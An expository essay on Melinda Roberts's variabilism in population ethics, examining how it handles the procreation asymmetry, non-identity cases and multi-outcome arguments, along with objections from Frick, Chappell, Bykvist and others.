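# Melinda Roberts's variabilism and the procreation asymmetry

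## The procreation asymmetry and Roberts's 1998 starting point

Variabilism is a theory about the moral importance of people who could exist but never do. Melinda Roberts, a philosopher at the College of New Jersey, developed it within population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many people will exist and who they will be. She uses it to explain how two judgments about having children can both be true. Many people find both judgments obvious, but philosophers have struggled to reconcile them.

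The procreation asymmetry is the pair of claims that, other things being equal, it is wrong to create a miserable person but permissible not to create a happy one. Suppose a couple could have a child whose life would go very well overall, at +10 on a scale where zero marks a life whose good and bad exactly balance. They decide not to, and their decision makes no difference to anyone else's wellbeing. They seem to have done nothing wrong. A second couple know that any child of theirs would live in unrelieved misery, at −10, and again no one else would be affected. It would be wrong for them to have a child. This is puzzling because the two lives are equally far from zero, yet only the second couple are under any obligation.

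The philosopher Jan Narveson coined a slogan for the intuition about happy children in the 1970s: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Bykvist (2024) opens his review of Roberts's 2024 book, *The Existence Puzzles*, with it. A few years after Narveson coined the slogan, McMahan (1981) introduced the name "the Asymmetry" in *Problems of Population Theory*. He credited the Asymmetry to Narveson and to common sense, then showed that Narveson's own theory could deliver only half of it. Narveson counted only effects on people for better or worse, and insisted that conceiving someone neither benefits nor harms that person. His theory therefore implies that the couple who forgo the +10 child deprive nobody of anything, but also that the couple who create the −10 child harm nobody.

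McMahan also noticed a possible solution, and Roberts's theory ends up close to it. This solution drops the claim that conception cannot benefit or harm, and instead holds that an act is worse for people only if there is, or will be, someone for whom it is worse. A miserable child then has a complaint about being conceived, but a happy child who is never conceived doesn't exist to have one. McMahan thought this version faced strong objections of its own, chiefly involving policies that lower the quality of life in the far future and also change who lives then.

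Nearly three decades on, McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, still called the pair "extraordinarily difficult to defend or justify", with good reason. Every life contains some suffering. If suffering counts against creating a person and happiness counts for nothing, then having any child at all is presumptively wrong, which nobody who holds the asymmetry wants to accept. So happiness has to cancel suffering within a life, yet any surplus of happiness must give no reason to create that life. McMahan admitted that he did not know why happiness would do the first but not the second. The familiar view that harming is worse than failing to benefit doesn't help much, since it weakens the reason to create happy people without removing it.

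One response is to give the asymmetry up. In *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, Chappell (2016) argued that common sense was never committed to it, because the enormous burdens of pregnancy and child-rearing are enough to explain why nobody has a duty to procreate. To remove these burdens, he imagines that a colony of flourishing people will pop into existence in some unreachable place unless you eat a particular apple. He thinks you surely have a reason not to eat it. The case is a fair test because the asymmetry applies only when other things are equal, and here they very nearly are. Readers who share Chappell's reaction don't need variabilism. Plenty of philosophers don't share it, and they still disagree about how to ground the asymmetry. In *The Parent Trap*, Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025) argue that theories on which right and wrong depend on what the agent chooses fail to yield it.

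Anyone who wants to keep both claims faces a dilemma, which Roberts sets out at length in *Abortion and the Moral Significance of Merely Possible Persons* (2010). Stating it requires two terms. An outcome is one complete way the future could go, including who exists and how well off they are. A person is merely possible relative to an outcome if they could exist but never do in that outcome. The +10 child is merely possible relative to the outcome in which the couple decline to have the child, and an ordinary future person relative to the outcome in which they go ahead.

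Roberts uses the name Inclusion for the position that merely possible people matter morally and that everything they miss counts. On this view, a woman who decides against a pregnancy has to weigh her own interests against those of a child whom her decision leaves with nothing. She may already have had much happiness and may expect more, so the child's claim looks stronger than hers, and an implausibly strict duty to procreate follows. Exclusion is her name for the opposite position, that merely possible people do not matter. That position removes the duty to procreate, but also the objection to creating a miserable child, whose suffering seems to have no weight while the parents are still deciding. If the child's misery would benefit people who already exist, creating the child could even become obligatory.

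### Maximising for each person separately

Roberts had been working on a way between these positions since her 1998 book *Child versus Childmaker*. The book defends a person-affecting view, on which an act or outcome can be wrong or worse only if it is worse for some person. It also answers two standard objections to such views, John Broome's charge of inconsistency and the non-identity problem, which is the puzzle of acts that seem wrong although the people they seem to harm would otherwise never have existed. Classical utilitarians try to maximise the total of everyone's wellbeing. Roberts also wants wellbeing maximised, but she doesn't add it up across people. In *Scholarship*, her annotated list of publications, she proposes that for each existing or future person, agents ought to make the choices that maximise that person's wellbeing, with exceptions to deal with trade-offs.

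The machinery is easiest to see in an article that restates it, Roberts (2002), in *A New Way of Doing the Best That We Can*. The alternatives there are accessible outcomes, those the agents have some chance of bringing about. Four principles do most of the work:

- Exculpating principle: agents do not wrong a person in outcome X if that person has no more wellbeing in any alternative.
- Inculpating principle: agents do wrong a person in X if that person has more wellbeing in some alternative Y, and nobody who exists in Y has more wellbeing in X.
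- Nonexistence principle: agents cannot wrong a person in an outcome where that person never exists.
- Person-affecting principle: an outcome is permissible if and only if agents wrong nobody in it.

In 2010 Roberts acknowledged that the inculpating principle should also have required that everyone in Y exists in X. Without this requirement, the principle could imply that agents acted wrongly in failing to help someone, even when they could have helped only by bringing other people into lives worse than those people might have had.

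The next assumption is that a person who never exists has a wellbeing of zero. In the original pair of cases, the miserable child then has −10 if the parents create the child and zero if they don't. Nobody in the childless outcome would do better in the other one. So the parents wrong the child by creating it, which makes creating it impermissible. If the parents decline to create the happy child, that child never exists, so they cannot wrong it, and declining is permissible. Because the scores are lifetime totals, happiness automatically cancels suffering within a life, which accounts for one of McMahan's two jobs. The nonexistence principle stipulates, but does not explain, that the surplus gives no reason to create anyone. Variabilism, which came later, replaces that stipulation with a rule about which losses count.

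The difference from utilitarianism shows up in what Roberts calls the genesis problem. Mom and Dad have one child, Victoria. A second child, Chuck, would have a good life, but having him would damage Mom's health.

| | No second child | Chuck exists |
|---|---|---|
| Dad | 5 | 5 |
| Mom | 5 | 3 |
| Victoria | 5 | 5 |
| Chuck | 0 (never exists) | 5 |

The totals are 15 and 18, so a utilitarian who maximises the total has to tell Mom to have Chuck. Roberts finds that extremely implausible. Her principles require Mom to decline, because Mom has less wellbeing with Chuck than without him, and nobody who exists in the outcome without Chuck would gain from his arrival. This is a much stronger result than Narveson's neutrality, and Roberts accepts it. She considers the reply that Mom cannot wrong herself by her own free choice, and is not persuaded. The stipulations make the result look harsher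 than it would be in life, where parents usually want the child and are happier for it. Still, on Roberts's principles, any loss of wellbeing to someone who exists anyway, however small, outweighs any amount of happiness for someone who need not exist.

Roberts needs more principles to handle trade-offs between people who exist either way. If one person has 1 and three people have 100 in the first outcome, while the one has 100 and the three have 1 in the second, Roberts counts how many people are in the bad position, without summing anyone's wellbeing. When two people could have either 9 each or 16 and 3, her basic principles give no verdict. Totalling their wellbeing favours the unequal split by 19 to 18, and Roberts thinks giving no verdict is better than favouring that split. She then proposes that agents first do the best they can for the worst off.

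In an early response, *Critical Notice of Child versus Childmaker*, Vallentyne (2000) distinguished two claims that the person-affecting slogan conflates. The first is that an act is wrong only if it would wrong someone. The second is that one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone. Vallentyne took Roberts's 1998 book to defend the first claim, and approved, because he thought it quite unlikely that any version of the second was coherent. Part of the difficulty is transitivity, the requirement that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

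For most of the book, Roberts asks which outcomes are permissible. Vallentyne objected that such verdicts have little bearing on what to do, because they ignore probabilities. Two women might each take a drug before conceiving, one with a one-in-a-million chance of damaging the child and the other with an even chance. If both are lucky, the outcomes may be equally good, even though the second woman's choice was less defensible. Vallentyne thought this problem was easy to fix, and that the core of the theory was just as plausible when applied to actions instead of outcomes.

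His distinction between wrongness and value has turned out to matter more than the repair. In 2002 Roberts still said she needed only rankings of how well each person fares, not an overall ranking of outcomes. By 2024, as Bykvist explains, she was ranking whole outcomes as better or worse and accepting that the ranking is transitive. That commits her to a claim about value, though a looser one than the claim Vallentyne doubted. On her later view, outcome B can be worse than outcome A without being worse than A for anyone, but only if some third accessible outcome is better than B for someone who exists in B.

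### Whether never existing can be better or worse for someone

If never existing is not assigned zero wellbeing, it cannot be compared with an existence at −10. The miserable child then has no more wellbeing in any alternative, and the exculpating principle clears the parents. Roberts conceded in a note that her verdict on "an anguished existence" depends on assigning that zero, an assumption she finds plausible and knows to be controversial. Vallentyne also accepted it, but Broome did not. He reasoned that if existing were better for someone than never existing, then never existing would have been worse for her, but had she never existed there would have been nobody for it to be worse for. The same reasoning counts against calling a miserable existence worse than none. Roberts (2003), in *Can It Ever Be Better Never to Have Existed at All?*, treats the possibility of such comparisons as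 critical to whether consequentialism should take a person-based form.

Her best-known reply is a comparison with dying. It makes sense to judge that going on living would be worse for someone than dying, even though, if they die, they are no longer around to enjoy the improvement. Roberts argues that it makes just as much sense to judge that coming into existence makes things worse for a child she calls the miserable Meg. In both cases, she argues, there is a subject, because the future could have unfolded in a way that included that person.

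Chappell (2013), in *Non-identity, Variability and Actualist Partiality*, thinks the analogy fails. Someone who dies tomorrow exists today, so later claims about what was better for them have someone to refer to. If Meg's parents never conceive her, she never exists. They can still be relieved that the world contains less suffering, but not relieved for her sake. McMahan makes the same distinction. It is awkward because beginning to exist and then dying at once seems hardly different from never existing. McMahan answers that death scarcely harms a being at the very start of its life, so the difference is real but tiny.

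This reply is stronger against some comparisons than others. Chappell grants that if the parents do create Meg, there is a subject, and we can regret her suffering for her own sake. Roberts needs Meg to have a complaint in that outcome. McMahan had already considered in 1981 whether an actual person could intelligibly regard never having existed as better or worse for them, as people seem to when they are glad or sorry to have been born. He found the reasoning inconclusive because the comparison appears to hold only if the parents create the person. Roberts, answering Chappell in the comments under his post, made the missing subject part of her case. She wrote that when a possible person never exists, the loss has no subject existing in that outcome, and that this is a perfectly good reason to give it no weight.

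Bykvist questions what it means to say that a person who never exists has zero wellbeing. Roberts compares it to saying that there is zero sugar in the kitchen, which means that there is no sugar there. Bykvist replies that this reading makes the assumption harmless, since everyone agrees that a person who never exists has no wellbeing, but that the assumption then no longer supports talk of losses. To lose wellbeing, in the ordinary sense, is to be worse off than you would otherwise be, which requires having a lower level of wellbeing, and someone who never exists has no level. *Persson's Merely Possible Persons* (Bykvist and Campbell 2020) makes the same point against Ingmar Persson, using temperature as the analogy. An object at zero degrees has a temperature, so it can be warmer or colder than another object, while something with no temperature can't be either.

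If wellbeing is more like sugar than temperature, Roberts has some support. An outcome without Meg contains none of her wellbeing, and none is more than −10, just as an empty account holds more than an overdrawn one. But this only compares amounts of wellbeing in outcomes. The sugar analogy does not show that the outcome without Meg is better *for Meg*.

If the critics are right, the permission not to create a happy child survives, since if never existing cannot be worse for anyone, there is no loss to discount. The prohibition on creating Meg is more vulnerable, because it requires that never existing really be better for her than −10. The complaint about the word "loss" need not trouble Roberts much. In 2010 Roberts defined it as shorthand for the fact that some alternative is better for the person, and said that a child who never exists incurs a loss but obviously does not suffer one.

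One fallback is a non-comparative notion of harm. Gosseries (2001), in a review of *Child versus Childmaker*, observed that one can care about how acts affect people without comparing two states of the same person. McMahan develops this into the idea that a miserable existence can be bad for Meg without being worse for her than anything else. But Roberts's notion of loss is comparative by definition, and she defends it against non-comparative rivals, so using this fallback would mean rebuilding her theory around a different notion of harm. McMahan also doubts that such a harm could give Meg's parents a reason, for her own sake, not to have her.

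## How variabilism decides which losses count

In her 2010 book, Roberts defines a person as bearing a loss in an outcome whenever agents could have given that same person more wellbeing, however unlikely they were to do so. Suppose a gunman shoots you in the arm, and is so angry that he would otherwise have shot you in the heart. You are better off than you would otherwise have been, but you still bear a loss because he could have refrained from shooting. Surgeons who restore a patient's sight sloppily also impose a loss if they could have restored more of it, even though the patient sees better than before. Pain alone is not a loss, so a painful vaccination imposes none if it leaves a child better off than any alternative would. Natural damage counts as a loss only if agents could have prevented it.

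Imposing a loss is not yet doing wrong. Agents often have to choose which of two people will do worse, and then someone bears a loss whatever they choose. Roberts therefore separates the question of which losses matter from the question of what agents may do about them. Her procedure has four steps:

1. Compare each person's wellbeing in an outcome with what that person has in every other accessible outcome, using zero wherever the person never exists. Any shortfall is a loss.
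2. Ask whether the person exists, at some time, in the outcome where they bear the loss.
3. If they do, count the loss in full. If they don't, discard it.
4. Apply separate principles of permissibility to the losses that remain.

Steps 2 and 3 make up variabilism. The name reflects the idea that everyone, including merely possible people, matters morally but variably, because only some of each person's losses count. This applies to actual people too. If your parents had never conceived you, you would have borne a loss that would not have counted morally.

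Here are the two couples from the procreation asymmetry, one of whom could have a child at −10 and the other a child at +10:

| Child | Choice | Child's wellbeing | Child's loss | Does the child exist there? | Does the loss count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miserable | Create | −10 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Miserable | Don't create | 0 | None | No | No loss to count |
| Happy | Create | 10 | None | Yes | No loss to count |
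| Happy | Don't create | 0 | 10 | No | No |

The two losses are the same size, and they differ only in whether the child exists in the outcome that contains the loss. To get from here to a verdict, Roberts uses principles that she hopes people on every side of the debate can accept. Two of them are enough for this case:

- Pareto principle for acts: an act is wrong if it imposes a counting loss on someone, an alternative is better for that person, and the alternative imposes no counting loss on anyone else (except people who bear one under the original act too, and fare no worse under the alternative).
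- Person-based requirement: an act is wrong only if it imposes a counting loss on someone.

Creating the miserable child is wrong by the Pareto principle, because not creating it is better for the child and causes nobody a loss that counts. Creating the happy child and declining to create it are both permissible by the person-based requirement.

Roberts's main application in the book is abortion, where the result depends on when a person begins to exist. She places that beginning at the first thought of a being that can survive from one moment to the next as the same individual. An abortion before then means the person never exists. The person's loss is very great but doesn't count, and the woman may have the abortion for any reason or none, unless someone else, such as her partner, would bear a far more serious loss than hers. After that point, the loss of almost a whole lifetime falls on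 someone who exists. Roberts thinks this loss will ordinarily outweigh the woman's, which makes late abortion ordinarily wrong. A variabilist could reject both the line between early and late abortion, which comes from a theory of what persons are, and the verdict on late abortion, which comes from a view about trade-offs.

### Gains, and the 2025 restatement

If the first couple decide against having the miserable child, the child is better off by 10 than it would have been. This gain should count, even though the child never exists to enjoy it. Roberts gave a rule for such cases in a 2011 article, which Frick (2014) examines closely in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*. A gain counts only when it avoids a loss that counts. Never existing spares the miserable child an ordinary loss, one it would have borne in an outcome where it exists, so the gain counts. Creating the happy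 child spares it only an existential loss, one borne in an outcome where it never exists, so that gain doesn't count.

The original rule would no longer produce the asymmetry if "gain" replaced "loss", so that a gain counted only if the person exists in the outcome where they receive it. The miserable child's gain from never existing would not count, because the child doesn't exist in that outcome. Nothing about the child would then favour leaving it uncreated, and the first half of the asymmetry would be lost. If gains that met the condition also counted in full, the second half would be lost too, because the happy child does exist in the outcome where it gains.

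In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) points out that gains and losses are two ways of describing the same facts. The weight of a loss therefore determines the weight of the gain that reverses it. Both rules then reduce to one: a difference in someone's wellbeing between two outcomes counts only if that person exists in the outcome where they do worse.

The same 2025 draft renames variabilism the loss distinction thesis and changes its logical form. In 2010, a loss counted if and only if its bearer existed in the outcome, and in 2011 ordinary losses had full moral significance. The 2025 thesis gives only a necessary condition for a loss to count, which is that its bearer exists in the outcome.

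The weaker thesis still permits a couple not to have a happy child, but it no longer implies that creating a miserable one is wrong, or even worse. For that, Roberts relies on the Pareto reduction principle, on which outcome x is worse than outcome y if everyone in y also exists in x, x is worse for someone in x, and x is better for no one in y. Adding a miserable child and changing nothing else meets these conditions. The weaker thesis is easier to defend, since someone could accept it and still think that some ordinary losses matter less than others, but it now needs the Pareto reduction principle to support the half of the asymmetry that concerns miserable children.

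### Why Roberts does not exclude people

Exclusion, the position that merely possible people don't matter, is simpler than variabilism, but who is merely possible depends on what agents do. The philosopher Caspar Hare distinguishes two versions of exclusion, and Roberts tests both in her 2010 book. On strong actualism, only people who exist at some time in the actual outcome matter. On weak actualism, only people who would exist if agents performed an act matter when we evaluate it.

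Strong actualism fails because it implies the opposite of both verdicts that the asymmetry requires. If the first couple never have the miserable child, that child isn't actual, so its misery doesn't matter and having it would have been permissible. If the second couple do have the happy child, that child is actual, so all its losses matter, including the one it would have borne by never existing, and it would have been wrong not to have it.

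Another of Roberts's cases involves Ann, who will exist anyway, and Bob, who need not. One act gives Ann 100 and leaves Bob out of existence. The other leaves Ann with zero and creates Bob at 100. Roberts thinks agents must choose the first act. Strong actualists can agree as long as agents in fact choose it. If agents create Bob instead, he becomes actual, so on this view the loss he would have borne by never existing weighs as much as Ann's, and creating him is permissible. Roberts objects, following Wlodek Rabinowicz, that whether an act is permissible cannot depend on whether anyone performs it. She made the same objection, "I can't make an otherwise permissible act wrong, simply by doing it," in the comments under *Non-identity, Variability and Actualist Partiality*, where Chappell had explored giving extra weight to the happiness of whoever turns out to be actual.

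Weak actualism leads to a contradiction in this case. When we evaluate the act that favours Ann, only Ann matters, so the act is obligatory. When we evaluate the act that creates Bob, both matter and their losses are equal, so that act is permissible. But it cannot be permissible if the act that favours Ann is obligatory.

Suppose next that agents must create either Cal or Dee, each of whom would live at −100. The options are equally bad, so it seems that agents may choose either. On strong actualism, whichever person they create, they have acted wrongly and should have created the other. On weak actualism, both acts are wrong. A variabilist counts each person's loss in the outcome where that person exists, finds the two losses equal, and concludes that both acts are permissible. The same losses count whichever act agents perform and whichever act we are evaluating. The losses that count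 are also fixed on inclusion, which counts existential losses too, but inclusion makes the choice between Ann and Bob a tie.

### Addition Plus

Roberts's most instructive case against excluding people is Addition Plus, which has three accessible outcomes. In the 2025 version, a happy person, p, exists in all three outcomes, and q exists only in y and z.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| p's wellbeing | 10 | 12 | 5 |
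| q's wellbeing | 0 (never exists) | 1 | 5 |
| p's largest loss | 2 | None | 7 |
| q's largest loss | 5 (existential) | 4 | None |

p does better in y than in x partly because q exists in y and can be used, for example as an organ donor or a slave. Choosing x seems permissible. But p exists in x and could have had 12 in y, so under variabilism p's loss of 2 counts against x, and a defender of x has to explain why x isn't wrong when y was available.

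Neither kind of actualist can explain the case when agents choose x. Since q never exists in x, actualists must ignore how q fares in y, so y is better for p and they can count nothing against it. Their view therefore implies that agents ought to have created q and treated q badly. A strong actualist can reply that if agents had done this, q would have been actual and the theory would have implied that the mistreatment was wrong. Roberts answers that the theory still mistakenly implies that x, which agents actually chose, was wrong.

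On variabilism, q's loss in y counts because q exists in y. Having 1 in y is a loss for q relative to z, where q has 5, but not relative to x. Still, y imposes a loss on q that counts, so the Pareto principle for acts no longer makes x wrong.

This answers one objection to x but doesn't yet show that x is permissible. In the 2010 book, where p has 11 in y and the other numbers are the same, Roberts completes the argument by ruling out y and z. Outcome z is wrong because p does better in x, and q's loss in x is merely existential. Outcome y is wrong because it leaves q at 1 when agents could have given both people 5. The argument against y needs a further principle that favours the worst off, since p's loss in z is larger than q's loss in y. Roberts admits that such a principle is somewhat controversial. Anyone who simply maximises total wellbeing will prefer y, which has a total of 13 on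 the 2025 numbers, while x and z each have 10.

So the case shows that a theory of this kind has to take account of q's loss in y, even if q never exists. But some of the case's force may come from the talk of slaves and organ donors. If z were not available, 1 would be the best q could have, so q would bear no loss in y, and Roberts's principles would require agents to create q to give p two extra units, even though someone who objects to y because it is exploitative would still object.

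### Whether the rule is arbitrary

Frick accepts the asymmetry and agrees that variabilism delivers both halves of it, but he complains that it does so in an ad hoc way. If avoiding losses for existing people always matters, he asks, why doesn't conferring gains on existing people always matter? Roberts had addressed this question in 2011, answering that she was looking for a principle that could hold both halves of the asymmetry without inconsistency, and that counting gains wherever the recipient exists would defeat that purpose. Frick takes this as a concession that variabilism "has no support beyond the fact that it captures the Asymmetry". In a 2013 post, Chappell likewise found no theoretical rationale for the rule.

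In her reply to that post, Roberts said that she had never offered variabilism as an argument for the asymmetry. She was answering the objection that nobody can hold both halves without contradiction. A consistent rule that yields both halves is enough to answer that objection, and the failures of actualism show that such a rule isn't trivial to find. Her answer succeeds if, as she assumes, never existing can be better or worse for a person. But McMahan, who argues by parity from the miserable child to the happy one, can grant that variabilism is consistent and still think it false.

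Her other point against Chappell, that an existential loss has no subject in the outcome where it occurs, does offer a rationale. She extends it to gains, which matter when they spare "a flesh and blood creature who suffers" a loss. I think this defeats the charge that the distinction is arbitrary, since someone might understandably care whether anyone is there to bear a loss. It doesn't fully answer Frick's question, because when a couple create the happy child, that outcome also contains a flesh and blood creature, who enjoys a life at +10. Roberts looks for a subject only in the outcome where the person does worse. That restriction is natural if morality is about not leaving people worse off than they need be, but it has no clear motivation if the good things in people's lives also give us reasons to create them.

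Roberts doesn't have much to say to someone who takes the second view. Asked why one loss matters and the other doesn't, she wrote in 2010, "It just does." In 2025 she grounds the rule in the existence condition, on which an outcome is worse than another only if someone exists in it for whom some accessible outcome is better. She finds this highly intuitive, but it is so close to the rule that anyone who doubts one will probably doubt the other. Frick looks for a deeper explanation by comparing procreation with promising. On his account, our reasons to give people wellbeing are conditional on their existing, much as a reason to keep a promise is conditional on having made it. Whether or not that comparison succeeds, it draws support from outside population ethics, and variabilism has no comparable support.

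Still, Frick's complaint goes a little too far, because the rule also gives plausible results for Cal and Dee and for Addition Plus. These cases mainly support counting the *ordinary* losses of people who may never exist, and Inclusion counts those losses too. The case for discarding *existential* losses has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from the judgment that Ann comes before Bob.

Chappell explains that judgment differently. In his version, Ann's quality of life is near zero, and we may favour her simply because it is especially important to help people who are badly off. To test this, he replaces her with Annabelle, who is already doing very well but could do better, and finds it less clear that helping her should take priority over creating a new happy person. A variabilist has to put Annabelle first, just as Roberts put Mom's health before the whole of Chuck's good life. Anyone who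 is unsure about putting Annabelle first has some reason to doubt that the original case supports variabilism.

Even if existing people do come first, existential losses might still count for something. Chappell thinks the case of Ann can establish at most that they count for less. Roberts uses "the two-tier view" for the position that enough existential losses can balance an ordinary one. She imagines agents who cause a two-year-old's wellbeing to fall from 10 to zero, and asks whether they could make up for it by creating twenty, thirty or forty more children at 10. She thinks no number would be enough, and complains that defenders of the view tend not to say what the ratio is. The complaint is weak, since plenty of sensible moral weights are imprecise. Her judgment about the two-year-old is more persuasive, but many people would also deny that agents could make up for mistreating one child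 by helping twenty children who already exist. If they are right, the example doesn't show that existential losses in particular weigh nothing.

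## Non-identity cases and choices among three or more outcomes

In the simplest form of the non-identity problem, a woman will have exactly one child. She could create X, whose life would go moderately well (+5), or Y, whose life would go very well (+10), and her choice affects no one else. Most people think she should create Y. Yet creating X does X no harm, because X's only alternative was never to exist. If existential losses weigh nothing, it is hard to see why it should matter which child she has.

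If she creates X, X could not have had more than 5 and so bears no loss. Y loses 10, but Y never exists in that outcome. If she creates Y, only X bears a loss, and X never exists in that outcome. A variabilist therefore counts neither loss and considers both choices permissible. The result would be the same with X at +1 and Y at +100.

Frick objects that variabilism therefore cannot explain why it matters that the woman create Y. Y's larger gain doesn't help, because creating Y spares Y only an existential loss. In her 2011 article, Roberts had already doubted that there was anything to explain. She asked whether it is really wrong to have a happy but genetically impaired child instead of a happier, less impaired one if doing so is best for everyone else. Frick was surprised that she didn't share the intuition that this is wrong, and concluded that people who do share it should look for another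 theory.

Some examples support Roberts. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Nonidentity Problem*, she asks whether your parents did wrong in having you if one of them could have had a better-off child with a genetically superior partner. Few people would say they did. But your parents presumably wanted to have a child with each other, whereas the choice between X and Y involves no such wish. Frick also needs to show only that the woman has some reason to prefer Y, and someone could accept this while agreeing with Roberts that creating X isn't wrong. On variabilism, the children's wellbeing gives her no such reason, so she could just as well choose X.

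Other defenders of the asymmetry have tried to supply the missing reason. Frick argues that the woman has a conditional reason to create the happier child if she is going to create somebody, though she has no reason to create anybody. Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, proposes that a life is unfortunate to the extent that it falls short of what human lives can be. X's life falls further short than Y's, which counts against creating X. Roberts finds no shortfall because she compares X's life only with what X could have had. But nearly every human life falls short of what human lives can be, so on Aaron's view something seems to count against creating almost anyone. For a variabilist, nothing counts against creating a happy child whose parents do everything they can for the child.

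### Cases in which the same person could have been better off

Roberts's main defence is that the case of X and Y is unlike the non-identity cases that trouble people most. In those cases, she argues, the agents could have done better for the very person they created.

Fertility treatment can lead to a pregnancy with so many fetuses that the infants are born with lasting disabilities. In *Modal Ethics Part I*, Roberts (2016) points out that the agents could have spared any one of the surviving infants these disabilities by reducing the number of fetuses earlier. Each survivor therefore bears an ordinary loss, even though it may seem that nobody has harmed them because none of them would exist without the treatment.

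Parfit's depletion case is harder. A community decides to use up its natural resources. People are slightly better off for two centuries, and then the quality of life falls greatly. Conservation would have changed when people conceived children, and with whom, so it would very probably have led to a completely different population. The people who live after the resources run out have lives worth living, which they seem to owe to depletion. Roberts (2007), in *The Non-identity Fallacy*, calls this the "can't-expect-better" problem and argues that it rests on a misuse of the low probability that any particular person will ever exist.

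Roberts's fullest illustration adapts a case from Gregory Kavka. Luc takes a pill that gives him mild, brief pleasure but will damage any child he then conceives. He conceives Andy, whose life is worth living despite a serious impairment. If Luc had not taken the pill, he would have spent slightly longer taking an aspirin and then conceived a healthy child called Ruth instead of Andy.

| | Pill | Aspirin, Ruth conceived | Aspirin, Andy conceived |
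|---|---|---|---|
| Andy | 8 | 0 (never exists) | 10 |
| Ruth | 0 (never exists) | 10 | 0 (never exists) |

Most discussions of the case leave out the last column. Roberts's argument for including it goes like this:

1. Andy could have had 10. No law of nature prevents Luc from taking an aspirin with the same movements and timing, and then conceiving Andy.
2. This was very unlikely, but just before Luc chose, Andy's existence was very unlikely whichever tablet Luc took. Having taken the pill, he might still have conceived a child a moment later, or gone on a trip around the world first.
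3. Suppose Andy's chance of existing is one in 100 million either way. His expected wellbeing, which is his wellbeing multiplied by that chance, is then 8 hundred-millionths of a unit with the pill and 10 hundred-millionths with the aspirin.
4. The aspirin is therefore better for Andy, whether we compare the outcomes in which he exists or his expectations before Luc chooses.

The argument that Luc did not harm Andy compares the 8 that Andy actually has with the tiny amount he could have expected from the aspirin. In a 2009 paper, Roberts traces the two-envelope puzzle to the same mistake. You hold one of two envelopes, one of which contains twice as much money as the other. The other envelope seems equally likely to hold double your amount or half of it, which averages out at more than you have, so it seems you should swap. But by the same reasoning, you should then swap back. The mistake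 is to treat the money in your hand as a known amount and the money in the other envelope as an expectation.

Roberts uses a Pareto principle to show that Luc also acted wrongly. The outcome in which Luc takes the aspirin and conceives Andy contains the same people as the actual one. It is better for Andy and, if we ignore Luc's brief pleasure, as Roberts does, worse for nobody.

A critic could stipulate that Andy could not have existed without the pill. Roberts replies that the pill would then be a fertility drug, and that it would no longer be clear that Luc did anything wrong. Her argument also depends on Andy's chance of existing being about the same with or without the pill. If the pill made his existence more than 1.25 times as likely, his expected wellbeing would be higher with it. Roberts accepts that some cases are like this. She doubts that it is clearly wrong to use a risky but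 effective fertility treatment when the safer alternative would probably produce no child.

A more serious difficulty is that Andy's expected loss is only 2 hundred-millionths of a unit, much too small to explain why taking the pill seems so wrong. Roberts could appeal instead to his actual loss of 2 units, which counts in full because he exists. She could add that Luc could be nearly certain that some child or other would bear a loss of about that size.

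Depletion is harder to condemn in this way. People alive now do slightly better if they deplete, so a Pareto principle doesn't settle the matter, and each particular future person's expected loss is tiny compared with what present people gain. Roberts therefore has to weigh the actual losses of those who live later. But she counts an outcome as accessible if agents have any chance of bringing it about, just as someone who doesn't know a safe's combination can still open it by turning the dial at random. By that standard, nearly everyone could have been better off, including the people who would live after conservation. The objection to depletion then has to be that it leads to much larger losses, which outweigh the small gains to people living earlier. This requires a principle about trade-offs as well as a correction to the probabilities.

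In the remaining cases, agents could not have done more for the same person. One involves a child with an untreatable genetic condition. In another, Parfit's fourteen-year-old girl has a baby now when she could have waited several years and had a different child, from a different egg, with a better start in life. Parfit also imagines women with a condition that would impair any child they conceived now, but that always disappears within two months. The case of X and Y is another example. Roberts accepts that such choices are permissible if they are best for everyone who ever exists, and says that they are at least not clearly wrong. This is easiest to believe about the untreatable condition, if the only alternative is to have no child. It is much harder to believe about the women who could wait two months, since waiting might be almost no burden, and Frick's objection remains strong in that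 case.

### Broome's argument about Charlotte

Roberts also uses a third outcome to answer Broome's charge of inconsistency. Suppose a couple have three options that differ only in what happens to a possible child, Charlotte. In A they don't have her. In B they have her and her life goes well, at a wellbeing level of 5. In C they have her and her life goes better, at a level of 10.

Broome argues against the idea that adding a happy person leaves an outcome exactly as good as it was. If this idea is right, A is exactly as good as B and as C, so B and C are equally good. But C is better than B, because it is better for Charlotte and worse for nobody. Roberts agrees that this refutes the idea. In 2016 she proposed replacing it with what she calls narrow neutrality, the view that adding a happy person never makes an outcome better but may make it worse.

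As Bykvist reconstructs it, Roberts's solution in *The Existence Puzzles* is that B is worse than A. It relies on the same two principles as her 2025 restatement of variabilism. Under the existence condition, an outcome can be worse than another only if someone in it could have been better off. The Pareto reduction principle determines how B compares with C.

The derivation has five steps:

1. A is not worse than C. Charlotte doesn't exist in A, and the people who do exist there could not be better off.
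2. C is not worse than A. Charlotte exists in C, but no accessible outcome is better for her.
3. So A and C are equally good.
4. B is worse than C by the Pareto reduction principle, since both contain the same people, B is worse for Charlotte, and B is better for nobody.
5. Since A is as good as C, B is worse than A.

The third step needs the extra assumption that every pair of outcomes can be ranked as better, worse or equal. Without it, two outcomes might not be equally good even though neither is worse. Many philosophers doubt this assumption. For instance, neither of two careers might be better than the other, and a slightly higher salary in one might still not make it better. If the two had been exactly equal, the higher salary would have made that career better. If A and C are related like the two careers, C can be better than B without A being better than B. Frick, who gives a similar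 three-outcome argument, states the assumption openly and calls it completeness.

The conclusion that B is worse than A is also surprising in itself, because Roberts holds that existing at 5 is better for Charlotte than never existing. B is therefore better than A for Charlotte and worse for nobody. Roberts explains the ranking by saying that Charlotte bears an ordinary loss of 5 in B, because the couple could have given her 10, but only an existential loss in A. The ranking makes sense as a criticism of parents who could easily have done more for their child. But it also implies that a couple who have firmly decided against C would do better not to have Charlotte than to give her a good life.

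If C is not accessible, B is the best the couple can do for Charlotte, so neither A nor B is worse than the other, and on the same assumption as before they are equally good. Whether B is worse than A therefore depends on whether the couple could have chosen C. Many philosophers and economists reject this kind of dependence because they think a comparison between two options should not change when a third becomes available.

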